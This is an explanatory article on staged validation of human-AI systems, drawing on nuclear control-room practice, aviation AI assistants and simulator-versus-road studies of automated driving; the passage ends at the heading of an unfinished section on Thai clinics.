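# Staged validation of human-AI systems through increasingly realistic simulation

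## What is staged validation, and why use it where people work with AI?

Staged validation is a method for finding out whether people and a machine perform safely together before anyone relies on them. A team runs a series of tests, typically starting with mock-ups and walkthroughs and ending in a full simulator or supervised live work. Each test builds on the results of the earlier ones. Nuclear engineers use the method for control rooms and call it multi-stage validation. Aviation researchers now follow a similar progression for AI assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers.

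Suppose an AI tool proposes the order in which aircraft should use an airport's only runway, and the tower controller sees that order as numbers on a screen. The developers show that the order is nearly always good. They have not shown whether the controller would notice a rare bad order, or have enough time left to act. A controller who has accepted two hundred good suggestions may no longer check the next one carefully. Another may distrust the tool and lose time checking it just when an aircraft breaks off its landing. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, illustrate their method with a tool of this kind and stress that safety is not an intrinsic property of an AI-based system. It also depends on the other equipment, the people and their procedures, and the conditions in which they work.

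### The basic terms

Validation means testing whether a system achieves its intended purpose in its intended setting, with its intended users. Verification means checking that a design has the characteristics its specification and design guidance require. For the runway tool, verification includes measuring whether the numbers are large enough to read from the controller's chair. Validation means having controllers use the tool through a busy hour and seeing whether the traffic stays safely apart. The tool can pass verification but fail validation if every digit is legible and controllers still miss a change in the order because they are looking out of the window.

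Human factors is the study and design of work so that people can do it safely and well. It covers workload, attention, trust, error and teamwork, so a controller's habit of accepting suggestions without checking them is a human-factors problem even when the software works perfectly. Staged validation therefore tests a sociotechnical system, which is the people, machines, procedures and working conditions together. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, cites an air traffic regulation that similarly defines a "functional system" as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment. If the tower changes how one shift hands over to the next, the system has changed, even if the software is the same.

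A testbed is the setting in which a team runs a test, from a paper mock-up to a full simulator or live operation. Fidelity is how closely a testbed resembles the real work in the ways that matter to the question being tested. A cardboard control desk has enough fidelity to show whether two people can reach the same telephone, but almost none for questions about time pressure. Those questions require a human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real users do the task and the simulated world responds to them. For example, when an air traffic controller tells a simulated aircraft to slow down, it slows down and the gap behind it closes.

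### Why one test is not enough

The traditional plan relies mostly on one large test at the end. Nuclear engineers call this test integrated system validation. It measures the performance of the complete design, with hardware, software and crew together, before approval to operate. Crews work through normal operation, disturbances and accidents in a simulator, and the validation team compares their performance with set requirements. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) keeps this test but explains what can go wrong when a project relies on it alone.

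One problem is the cost of fixing faults late. By the time a complete control room exists, the designers have settled its main features, so a fault found then may be awkward to fix. The project has to design a remedy, build it and test again, which delays operator training and licensing.

Limited coverage is harder to fix with money. A plant can go wrong in far more ways than crews can rehearse in a few weeks of simulator time. Suppose ten crews each complete ten scenarios without a serious failure. Even if all hundred runs were independent, which runs by the same crew are not, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence, and only for conditions like those tested. In 2015 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gathered 28 invited specialists in Charlotte, in the United States, to discuss how validation could give "reasonable confidence" in a control room. Its questions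 included whether inferential statistics are meaningful in this setting. The proceedings, *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), name the obstacles as the complexity of plants, the diversity of operating conditions and limited resources.

A final test can also hide faults, because skilled operators work around faulty equipment. If a new alarm system ranks its alarms poorly, a crew in a complete control room may read the state of the plant from other displays and still finish the scenario well. The evaluators then record a pass, and the alarm system goes into service with the fault. Testing the alarm system by itself, before integration, would have exposed the fault. This is probably the best argument for stages, since a longer and more expensive final test would have the same problem.

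With only one test, the team also has no chance to try out its scenarios and measures beforehand. If its workload questionnaire turns out to be too coarse to distinguish a hard scenario from an easy one, the team will discover this only after the crews have left.

Running the single test at the start instead creates different problems. A team that tries a concept on a mock-up can still change almost anything, but it is studying a system that does not exist yet. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's task group regarded validation at this point as more a prediction than a demonstration. The team may see a display without its procedures, and the participants have barely used the new equipment. Later design changes can also make the early result irrelevant. The task group therefore wanted later stages to test every design change made since, unless the team can show that the change does not affect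 performance or that earlier tests already covered its effects. For instance, if controllers coped with suggestions that arrived five seconds late, earlier tests already cover a version with a two-second delay.

In the task group's definition of staged validation, each activity has its own objective, method and result, and each helps to determine whether the system can fulfil its purpose. The team must also be able to combine or compare results across stages. Repeating one test five times does not qualify, and five different tests on the same version of the design count as one stage unless each builds on the one before. The group also excluded cases where a plant modernises its control room over three shutdowns and operates in between, because each return to service needs a validation that can stand on its own.

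### What AI adds

All of this applies to an ordinary alarm panel. AI strengthens the case for stages and also makes the stages harder to run.

In conventional software, engineers write the rules and can trace each function back to a requirement. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so its performance depends on how well those examples match the traffic, weather and equipment it will encounter in use. EASA wants developers to describe precisely how and where people will use the system, partly because that description determines which data they must collect. Test scenarios must therefore challenge the person and also test the model in conditions that its training data covered thinly, and a simulator that produces only typical traffic does neither well.

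Users also cannot follow such a system's reasoning. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that no amount of theoretical training will change this for pilots unless the system's designers add a layer of explanation. A pilot who cannot check the reasoning has to judge the tool by experience, and may trust it too much or too little. EASA (2026) warns of both in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Trust takes time to settle, so a first session with an unfamiliar prototype is a weak guide to what users will do after a month.

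Meanwhile, the software changes between tests. The same EASA paper notes that AI-based systems may be sensitive to model updates, and the agency's 2024 guidance covers only models that developers have "frozen" by the time of approval. Freezing a model settles which version enters service, but it doesn't help a team that ran its mock-up study on one version and its simulator trial on a later one.

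Authority also shifts gradually from the person to the machine. EASA's March 2024 concept paper divides AI applications into three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | Type of application | Who decides and who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Assistance: human augmentation | The person decides and acts, with better information from the system |
| 1B | Assistance: support for decisions | The person decides and acts; the system helps to select the decision or action |
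| 2A | Teaming: cooperation | The system carries out tasks under a division fixed beforehand, in service of the person's goal; the person oversees and can override |
| 2B | Teaming: collaboration | Person and system pursue a shared goal and can redivide tasks as they work; the person oversees and can override |
| 3A | Advanced automation with a safeguard | The system decides and acts; a person monitors remotely |
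| 3B | Advanced automation without supervision | The system decides and acts alone |

Whether a tool is at Level 1 or Level 2 depends on who carries out the action, and a small design choice can move it from one to the other. A runway assistant that only proposes an order belongs at 1B. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places one prototype at 2A because it puts a new order into effect if the controller does nothing for a short time. The validation team must then find out whether controllers notice and object before the time runs out, which it does not need to do at 1B.

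At 2B, the division of labour can change during operation. In EASA's example of a descent, the system manages speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim, and the two can reassign their tasks during the flight. Testers have to check whether the pilot always knows who is responsible for which task. Designers have not settled whether they want such a partner. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where designers of digital assistants asked whether they needed a teammate or just a tool. The paper judges current levels of automation insufficient for effective teaming.

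The scheme is still expanding. EASA's 2026 conference paper includes a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information but have no direct user and no link to a decision. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to Level 3, with comments due by 12 August.

### From control rooms to AI assistants

The nuclear industry had a written method for the final test by the 1990s. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) set out a methodology and review criteria for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Around the same time, projects in Canada and South Korea were running smaller tests before the large one. Engineers called this practice stepwise, phased, incremental or staged, and sometimes used the same word for different practices. Many of the specialists at the 2015 workshop thought it was a promising way to reach reasonable confidence, but it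 had no agreed definition, so the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency set up its task group to write one.

Aviation has a similar progression in its readiness scales, which rate how mature a technology is and how ready it is for its intended users. Stroeve and colleagues repeat their assessment as a design moves up these scales. They argue that developers who leave safety, legal and human-factors questions until late risk expensive redesign and missed hazards. The industry has reason to be wary of learning about problems in service. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes how computer screens replaced cockpit dials and a spate of accidents followed in which automation played a part. AI is also developing too fast for the industry to accumulate experience first, as it used to. In 2026, Stroeve and colleagues knew of no AI system with a medium level of automation in active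 aviation use, so nobody can yet compare the results of staged tests on such systems with a record in service.

### Evidence of safety, or a design aid?

Practitioners disagree about whether early tests are part of the proof that a system is safe, or only help designers improve the system before a final test that provides the proof. A regulator has to decide between these views when a developer asks to test a feature less thoroughly at the end because it did well in early tests.

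Design tests and validation tests can look identical, with users working through scenarios while someone takes measurements. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's task group separated them by purpose and control. Designers run design tests, which can be informal, to choose between options or refine a detail. A validation team sets its pass criteria in advance, keeps some independence from the designers, and leaves them to fix any problems it finds.

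Early results can strengthen the evidence from the final test. Suppose an alarm system passes when tested alone, is added to the control room unchanged, and performs the same way in the final test. Because two separate results agree, the final result is less likely to be luck. A series of tests can also cover more scenarios than any single test.

The doubts are mostly practical. When the task group showed its draft to twelve outside experts, some saw too little benefit in validating at the planning stage, and some of the activities there looked more like verification. The group removed planning and requirements from its example. Few organisations could afford to keep an independent, qualified team working from the first concept to the full simulator. The group was willing to accept mixed teams in early stages but conceded that they could blur the line between design and validation. It also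 described the method's benefits as potential and experience with it as limited, which is fair, because the case for stages rests more on engineering reasoning than on measured comparisons with projects that ran only a final test.

The group's answer was to match the rigour of each test to how the team will use its result. This is sensible, and it shifts the dispute from when a test took place to how the team ran it. A walkthrough in which designers rearrange the screen while controllers talk is a design aid, and may be the most useful session of the project. It can also count as modest evidence if someone outside the design team judges it against criteria set beforehand, and if the feature in question survives into the final design. That last condition is harder to meet with AI assistants, because an engineer who retrains a neural network can't list the tasks affected, as they usually could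 after moving a button, and must test again to learn what changed.

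## Which tests belong to which stage?

A team can test only what it has built, so the state of the design limits which tests it can run. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency defines four stages on this basis. At the concept stage, the team looks for evidence that the basic idea meets its requirements. At the subsystem stage, it tests parts such as the alarm system and decides whether they are ready to be combined with the rest. At the integrated-system stage, crews use the complete design. Once the system is in operation, the team monitors whether it still supports safe work as staff use and maintain it.

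The stages must also fit the agency's three defining characteristics of multi-stage validation: the activities are distinct, each bears on whether the system achieves its purpose, and the team can combine or compare their results. The agency's task group first wrote "data" instead of "results", but changed the word after outside experts doubted that anyone could soundly pool raw data across stages. Their doubt was reasonable, because a response time from a mock-up and one from a busy simulator measure different things.

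The four stages leave the choice of testbed open. A concept test, for example, may use a paper layout or a fairly sophisticated simulator, as long as fidelity generally rises as the design matures. For an AI assistant, there are seven kinds of test to choose from, roughly in the order below.

### From a walkthrough to live use

A hypothetical alerting assistant supports controllers who direct aircraft between airports. It warns them when a climbing aircraft looks likely to pass through the altitude at which it should level off, perhaps into the path of another. The alert appears 30 seconds before this would happen. The pilot and the aircraft need 15 of those seconds to respond to an instruction, so the controller has 15 seconds to notice the alert, check it and speak.

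An expert walkthrough needs only a drawing and some written scenarios. Two or three experienced controllers and a human-factors specialist go through each scenario and work out what the controller would need to know and do at each step. They might discover that the alert shows the aircraft's call sign but not the altitude where it should stop. The specialist counts such gaps and notes where the experts disagree. Walkthroughs are inexpensive and can find many problems, but the experts only describe what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do when four pilots call at once.

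A static mock-up shows people the design at its real size, as printed screens or a cardboard desk. Participants find, read and reach for things while the team records times and mistakes. *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), a standard from the US Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, allows early participants to be students, colleagues or retired experts. Students can show that the lettering is too small, but not where a working controller looks. A still picture also can't show whether people notice an alert when it appears.

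The team can study behaviour before the AI exists by having a hidden person play its part, a method known as a "Wizard of Oz" trial. HAIKU, a European research project, took this approach with an assistant for coordinating drones and air taxis over cities. Stroeve and colleagues note that the assistant contained no AI at that point. Working controllers should take part if possible, because the trial studies their reactions. The hidden person can send false alerts at planned times, and the team records whether controllers check them, obey them or start to ignore them.

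A trial in which a hidden person plays the model cannot show whether a real model could do the job. A machine-learning model may also fail in ways that the person would not think to imitate. In *Implications of Human Reliability Analysis for Human Readiness Levels*, Boring (2022) wants reviewers to check that such demonstrations do not go beyond what the technology could realistically do.

Part-task simulation uses a working prototype but covers only part of the job. Controllers might handle climbing aircraft and alerts without any telephone calls or handovers. The team measures response times, errors and workload, and can attribute the results to the assistant because little else is going on. For the same reason, response times will probably be shorter than they would be in the full job. At this stage, HFES expects participants to be independent of the design team and to resemble the intended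 users.

In a full simulation, licensed controllers do the whole job with their usual colleagues, procedures and interruptions. The scenarios include emergencies and failures of the assistant. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency leaves to this stage the requirements that earlier tests could not cover because parts were missing or operators lacked practice. These include workload and staffing in demanding situations, and the crew's overall grasp of what is happening. The team measures these and outcomes such as how often aircraft come too close together. A trial of a few weeks can't reveal habits that take months to form, and the simulated traffic includes only the variation its designers built in.

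Shadow mode means running a system on live data without letting its output affect the work. The alerting assistant would receive the real radar feed while controllers worked as usual without seeing its alerts. Analysts would later compare the alerts with what the aircraft did. Medical researchers also call this silent mode, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says it shows the true mix of cases, which past data may miss. Aviation has the same need. The runway assistant that Stroeve and colleagues assessed predicts landing times with a model that learned from about 1,000 hours of training simulations, so success in a simulator is weak evidence that it can predict real arrivals.

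Running a system in real time also tests whether it has enough computing power. Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, is developing AI agents that direct air traffic. The agents failed their first trials. The project's explanation, published by CANSO, the trade association for air traffic service providers, was that the agents' method was sound but they lacked processing power.

Hospitals provide some of the clearest examples of shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British service that hid the AI's findings from radiologists and reviewed those findings afterwards. The results helped staff configure the system and prepare its safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

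Shadow mode doesn't test users, which seriously limits its value for validation. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* distinguishes evaluations that predict success in the clinic from those that don't by whether they include people's responses to the tool. Shadow mode can also leave the machine's performance unclear. If the controller spots the climb unaided and stops the aircraft, analysts can't be sure whether the hidden alert was right. A report that a system "passed" shadow mode also means little without details, because there is no standard way to run it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in medical use, reports that silent trials differ widely in their terms and reporting, and that formal guidance is lacking.

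In limited live use, the system's output can affect the work, but under restrictions. For AI agents in pathology laboratories, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends human approval of the system's actions, limited privileges and a fallback that staff have already tested. Operation Blue Skies, a current example in air traffic control, uses AI forecasts to help aircraft over the Atlantic avoid forming warming contrails. Controllers make small changes to the altitudes of participating flights. They use existing procedures and work in quieter periods, according to International Airport Review. The British Aerospace Technology Institute says there will be roughly 20 to 40 test days in each of two winters, starting in 2026–27.

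In live use, ordinary staff work with the tool on ordinary shifts, so the team can see how their use of it changes over time. For brain-scan software, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* suggests comparing clinicians with and without AI on their decisions, review time and serious errors. The restrictions that make live use safe also limit what the team can learn. For example, a trial run only in quiet hours doesn't test the tool in busy ones, and the emergencies that matter most may not occur during the trial.

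### One assistant through all seven tests

The table lists one question, one measure and one pass criterion for each test of the alerting assistant. "Checks" means that the controller opens the aircraft's climb data before speaking to the pilot, an action the computer can log. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Question | Measure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert walkthrough | Does the alert give the controller enough information to act? | Scenarios in which three experts can each choose a first action from the drawing alone | 12 out of 12 |
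| Static mock-up | Is it clear which aircraft the alert concerns? | Share of printed radar pictures on which controllers point to the right aircraft within 3 seconds | At least 95% |
| Wizard of Oz trial | Do controllers check alerts before acting? | Share of false alerts that they check, when two arrive each hour | At least 90% |
| Part-task simulation | Can controllers respond in time? | Time from the alert to the start of the instruction | 15 seconds or less for at least 95% of alerts |
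| Full simulation | Do controllers still notice a dangerous climb when the assistant misses it? | Time to notice, compared with working without the assistant | Average delay of less than 2 seconds, at 95% confidence |
| Shadow mode | Does real traffic set off too many false alerts? | False alerts per hour at each controller's position, over three months | No more than 2 |
| Limited live use | Do controllers keep checking once the tool is familiar? | Share of alerts that they check in the third month | At least 90% |

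The tests depend on one another. The Wizard of Oz trial shows that controllers keep checking when they receive two false alerts an hour, and shadow mode shows whether the real model stays within that rate. If the model produces five an hour, the trial result no longer applies, and the team must either improve the model or find out how controllers behave with five. Limited live use measures again whether controllers keep checking, this time with the real system and after the novelty has worn off.

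The criteria also come from different sources. The 15 seconds is a requirement set by the time available. In the full simulation, the benchmark is the same job done without the assistant. This criterion is deliberately demanding. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" would not meet it, because small trials often miss real differences. The team has to run enough scenarios to show that any delay is short.

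### What simulated operators can add

Real controllers are scarce and expensive, and early in a project there may be nothing for them to use. Computer models of operators can fill part of the gap. Wang and Pinto (2023) explain in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that a virtual test needs models of the machine, its environment and the human. The human is the hardest of these to model, while engineers can model the machine because they are designing it.

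Some models of human behavior are simple and well established. Fitts' law, for example, predicts that the time a person takes to point at a target rises linearly with log(*D*/*W*), where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. Doubling a button's width therefore saves as much time as halving the distance to it. A designer can use this to compare two layouts before anyone builds either.

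Larger models simulate perception, decisions and workload together. For the alerting assistant, a team could simulate 100,000 climbs with varied alert times, radio delays and controller response times, look for combinations in which the 15 seconds run out, and then test the worst combinations with real controllers. Stroeve and colleagues list simulations of interacting people and machines as useful from the second of nine levels of human readiness, and tests with real users in a simulation from the fifth.

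Human reliability analysis is a related method that estimates how often people will make particular errors. One version, SPAR-H, starts from a basic error rate and multiplies it for poor conditions. Boring works through an example with a basic rate of 1 in 1,000. A highly complex task multiplies it by 5, and a missing or misleading display multiplies it by 50:

0.001 × 5 × 50 = 0.25

The controller would then fail one time in four. Boring considers such figures highly uncertain, so they are better for ranking problems than for predicting accident rates.

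Boring also uses the method to address a weakness of tests with people, which is that they can miss rare errors. If an error occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a trial of 100 independent attempts has only about a 10% chance of catching it. As a system improves, a trial becomes less likely to catch its failures. Boring therefore wants error models at every level of readiness, including late ones, where they can help identify dangerous scenarios to run in the simulator. Boring reads the HFES standard as a caution that modelling may belong mainly at the low levels.

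Both positions are reasonable if the model only helps to decide where to look. Using a model becomes a problem when its output replaces observation. Wang and Pinto describe trust, workload and boredom as hidden states that are hard to define and cannot be measured directly. Someone who models trust in a new AI assistant therefore has to assume how trust grows and how it affects the way controllers check the assistant's work. The simulation shows what follows from those assumptions, but finding out whether they are true requires observing controllers as they use the assistant.

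### Two readiness scales

Aviation and defence projects often track progress on numbered scales. NASA created the technology readiness level (TRL) scale in the 1970s, with nine steps from basic principles to successful use. The human readiness level (HRL) scale has nine matching steps for how ready the technology is for its intended users. The US Department of Defense adopted the HRL scale in August 2025 (*DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025). On both scales, levels 1 to 3 cover research, 4 to 6 cover demonstrations, and 7 to 9 cover full-scale testing and use. Most of the tests described above fall between levels 4 and 8.

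| Level | Technology readiness (TRL) | Human readiness (HRL) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | The team has finished modelling, part-task tests and comparisons of design options |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The team has evaluated prototypes with users in realistic part-task simulations |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The design for users is mature, and the team has demonstrated it in a high-fidelity simulation or the real setting |
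| 7 | A system prototype works in its operational environment | Representative users have fully tested the design in its operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests | Representative users have fully tested the finished system in real operations, and it has approval |

HRL and TRL should rise together. A low HRL beside a high TRL is a warning that the machine's design is becoming fixed before anyone knows whether people can use it. Judi See, who chaired the committee behind the HRL standard, says in Sandia's *Setting standards* that once a design is fixed, "what you're left to do is train the user." The standard cites studies from the 1990s in which changes cost up to 60 to 100 times more after the design was final. Those figures are old and will not fit every project, but it is hard to dispute that late changes cost more.

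In its January 2021 draft, the committee graded risk by how far the HRL lagged behind the TRL. Up to TRL 5, a lag of one level meant medium risk, two levels meant high risk, and three or more meant very high risk. From TRL 6, a lag of one level meant high risk, because engineers largely freeze the design at TRL 7. Boring gives the example of a company that perfects its reactor hardware before working out how operators will run it. The regulator cannot license the reactor until the company shows that people can operate it safely.

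Shadow mode can create the same gap between TRL and HRL. It puts the technology into its operational environment, as TRL 7 requires, but the people who will use it have not seen any of its output. A system with months of excellent shadow results may seem nearly finished when its HRL is still 4 or 5.

The opposite gap, where the HRL is ahead, is less worrying early on. HFES considers a lead of one or two levels safe at that stage, since a Wizard of Oz trial studies users before the technology exists. The HRL cannot reach 7 without working hardware and software, because users would have nothing real to test.

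In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, Yalim and Handley (2025) propose that an AI project meet both a technical and a human condition before it leaves each level. Their example is a model that decides which maintenance jobs are most urgent. Before the project leaves level 4, developers must train the model to meet its performance targets, and maintenance staff must try an early prototype on part of their work. Requiring both makes it harder for a project to advance on accuracy alone.

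One weakness of the scales is that a single number omits much about how a system was tested. The HRL standard lets qualified specialists choose the methods, so two projects at HRL 6 may have run quite different tests. A reviewer still has to ask which users took part and which failures they faced.

### How strict each test must be

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends grading the rigour of a test by how much depends on its result. A team can vary the independence of the testers, the realism of the testbed and how closely everyone follows the data collection procedure. Documentation should increase with rigour. If an early test had looser controls, the agency wants the final record to explain why they were looser and how that affects the interpretation of the result.

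Any test, even an early one with a cardboard desk, needs strict controls if no later test will examine the same question. If the alerting team relies on its mock-up alone to show that controllers can identify the right aircraft, it needs representative controllers, an independent observer and a written record. If the full simulation will measure the same thing, a mixed group of designers and outsiders may be enough for the mock-up. The agency also wants teams to start early on anything novel, complex or critical to safety, which describes most AI assistants. Teams can start later on a modest update to a familiar display.

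If the same assistant's designers show controllers two alert colours and keep the one controllers notice faster, they are running a design test. It becomes validation when the team checks whether controllers notice the alert quickly enough for its purpose, against a threshold it set before seeing the results. Evaluation specialists call design testing formative and validation summative. One session can serve both purposes, provided that nobody adjusts the threshold to fit the result.

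The outside experts had doubts about validating at the planning stage, but most accepted validation once a concept design existed. The task group did not rule out earlier activities, but it required that any activity be able to meaningfully address how the design will affect performance. That seems a workable criterion. Walking controllers through an alert can meet it, but checking that a list of requirements is complete is closer to verification because it doesn't show how a controller will perform.

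The group had a similar argument about the last stage, monitoring in service. Some experts did not want to call it "validation", because people might no longer know when a system had been validated. The group kept it as a stage because long-term use can reveal things that a simulator cannot. The objection still matters to anyone who has to approve a system, because approval needs a date and enough evidence on that date, whatever the team plans to learn later.

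## How well does behaviour in a simulator predict behaviour in real work?

When a regulator assesses a system, much of the evidence about users comes from simulators, because the finished system has done little or no real work. Studies of drivers give the best idea of how far to trust this evidence. Simulators often show correctly which of two conditions is worse, but the exact times and error rates are less dependable. Simulators are least dependable for habits that take months to form.

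### Three kinds of fidelity

Physical fidelity is how closely a testbed looks, sounds and moves like the real workplace. Functional fidelity is how closely the testbed's equipment behaves like the real equipment, so that the same action produces the same response after the same delay. Psychological fidelity is how closely the test's demands on a person's attention, memory and judgement match those of the real work. A team can buy physical fidelity fairly directly, but the other two depend more on how it designs the test.

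Suppose a team wants to know whether controllers still notice a dangerous climb when the alerting assistant fails to warn them that an aircraft is about to pass its assigned altitude. The team hires a simulator with real consoles, working radios and an exact copy of the control room. To get enough data from a two-hour session, it makes the assistant miss four climbs. If a controller in service would meet one such miss in 500 hours, the session contains misses at a thousand times the real rate, and after the second one any sensible controller watches every climb. The team records excellent performance from people who never had the long run of correct alerts that might have made them stop looking. A plain desktop display, used for an hour a day over several weeks with a single miss near the end, would be a better test, even though it would look much less impressive.

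Poor functional fidelity can also go unnoticed. Researchers have often repeated an experiment in which an automated car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game, then asks the participant to take over, commonly seven seconds before a hazard. At 120 km/h a car covers 233 metres in that time, so its sensors would have to recognise the hazard from at least that far away. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, doubt that real sensors can do this reliably. They also ask why a car that could do it would hand over to a distracted person instead of braking.

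The same critics point out that drivers were asked to take over in 93% of the take-over times that researchers had reported. But in real test cars in the United States, safety drivers initiated about three-quarters of 159,840 recorded switches to manual control. Simulator participants, who respond to a warning, therefore have an easier job than safety drivers, who often have to notice a problem without one.

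A team testing an AI assistant also has to decide whether to put the actual AI into the simulator. In *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation*, Holland, Whitaker and colleagues (2025) argue that it should, because a simplified stand-in cannot accurately represent the AI's performance and the real software is easy enough to install. They are writing about military exercises, but the argument applies equally to a control tower. Even the real model, though, may make different mistakes on tidy simulated radar data than on the real feed.

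### Absolute and relative validity

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as real work. For example, controllers who take nine seconds to answer an alert in the simulator would also take nine seconds on duty. A simulator has relative validity if an effect has the same direction, or the same relative size, in both settings. Suppose a new alert sound shortens responses from 12 seconds to 9 in the simulator, and from 8 seconds to 6 on duty. The simulator's response times are too long, but they correctly show that the new sound cuts response time by a quarter.

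Relative validity is enough for choosing between two alert sounds, but not for showing that 95% of responses begin within 15 seconds, because that criterion depends on the response times themselves. For a limit on added delay, such as "no more than two seconds slower than without the assistant", the simulator must reproduce the size of the difference, even if the individual times are wrong.

Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019), in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, reviewed 44 studies that compared simulated driving directly with driving on a road, using measures such as average speed, lane position and number of errors. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies, and the results were not valid in a third. They found no straightforward relationship between a simulator's fidelity and its validity. The studies also differed in what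 they counted as real driving, so "about half" is not the chance that any particular simulator is valid. Still, the record is poor enough that a team should have evidence for its own simulator and its own measure.

Agreement between simulators does not show that either one predicts behaviour in real work. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, thirty experienced drivers completed seven scenarios in each of two simulators and then took a road test with an expert assessor. Performance in the two simulators was largely similar in absolute terms, but it had little relationship to performance on the road. Part of the reason may be that driving is not a single skill. Even on the road, drivers who made many errors of one type did not reliably make many of another, so there was little consistent overall performance for any simulator to predict.

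### Taking over from an automated car

Driving has far more of these comparisons than nuclear power or air traffic control could, because a researcher can repeat a simulator experiment on a test track but can't stage a reactor accident to see whether the crew behaves as it did in training. The take-over experiments are also the closest match to working with an AI assistant, because they test a person who must step in after a machine has been doing the work. Drivers differ from pilots and controllers in training and selection, so the numbers below do not apply in a cockpit, but the reasons why behaviour differs between simulator and road probably do.

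*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 others on British motorways. The simulator was a complete, stationary Jaguar cab with a 140-degree projected view. On the road, participants drove a Tesla with Autopilot on and a safety driver beside them. In both settings, a recorded voice asked them to take control or told them that automation was available. They were told to act only when they felt it was safe.

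| Measure | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to take back control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Longest time to take back control | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Median time to hand control to the car | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| Median overall workload rating | 5.16 | 4.75 |

Drivers took about one and a half times as long to take back control in the simulator as in the Tesla, so the simulator lacked absolute validity. The reason for the gap is less clear. Drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a touchscreen, while those in the Tesla could brake, steer or push a lever beside the wheel. The Tesla drivers had also used driver-assistance systems before and had taken extra training for the insurance. Eriksson and colleagues think the setting explains most of the gap, because earlier studies of other in-car tasks found differences of similar size. That is plausible, but their experiment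 cannot separate the effect of the setting from that of the touchscreen.

Their case for relative validity rests on a correlation of 0.97 between take-over times in the two settings, which is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers paired drivers by sex, age and experience, pooled the times from each setting, sorted both lists from shortest to longest, then correlated them. Sorting makes almost any two lists of times correlate strongly. If four drivers take 2, 3, 4 and 9 seconds in a simulator, and their partners on the road take 8, 3, 2 and 1, the slowest driver in the simulator has the fastest partner, and the correlation is −0.72. After sorting, the road times become 1, 2, 3 and 8, and the correlation is 1.

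The figure of 0.97 shows that the two sets of times have a similar shape, with most people fairly quick and a few very slow. This is useful to designers, who have to allow for the slow ones. It does not show that the simulator predicts who will be slow, or that changing the warning would have the same effect in both settings. The workload ratings are no stronger evidence. They did not differ significantly between the settings, but with so few people a real difference could easily have been missed, and the ratings of paired drivers were practically unrelated.

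People also reacted significantly faster on a test track than in simulator studies. Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track*, put 22 people through four critical take-overs each. Reading on a handheld device barely slowed their reactions, but people who had been holding the device controlled the car worse afterwards and got into more dangerous situations, which reaction times alone would not have shown.

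Simulator studies had also suggested that people drive more roughly after a period of automation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, tested this with 17 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car to imitate automation. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, participants had to take over and steer through a lane of cones that imitated roadworks. Nobody crashed, and they began to steer no later than they had when driving manually throughout. Their peak accelerations were 1.2 to 1.3 times those in manual driving, compared with 1.7 times in one simulator study and two to three times in another.

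This contrast is weaker than it looks from the figures, because the three studies measured acceleration differently and timed the request differently. On the track, the request came five to seven seconds before the cones came into view, which gave people time to put down their game and find the pedals. In the earlier simulator studies, the request and the hazard appeared together. The Volvo participants had also practised with the cones. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that simulators exaggerate the effect, but they say someone would have to run the same procedure in both settings to find out.

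Drivers also coped in ordinary traffic. In *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023), Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues gave thirty drivers requests to take over, and all of them switched the automation off within ten seconds. Where drivers were looking when the request came mattered more than how many requests they had already received.

More realistic tests do not always give more favourable results. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, combined four experiments on tracks and public roads. They did not confirm the severe effects that simulator studies had reported for automated driving with a timely request to take over. But when the car only assisted and the driver was supposed to keep watching the road, a notable number of drivers hit an obstacle after a period in which the assistance had worked almost perfectly. No drivers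 crashed when they received a request to take over before the same obstacle. Even drivers who took over safely looked at the road less than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds afterwards.

The drivers who crashed are the more worrying case for AI assistants, because a controller supervising a runway tool is in much the same position as a driver supervising a self-steering car. Both have to notice a fault without any warning from the machine, even though plenty of experience suggests that no fault will occur.

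### An accurate system in Thai clinics

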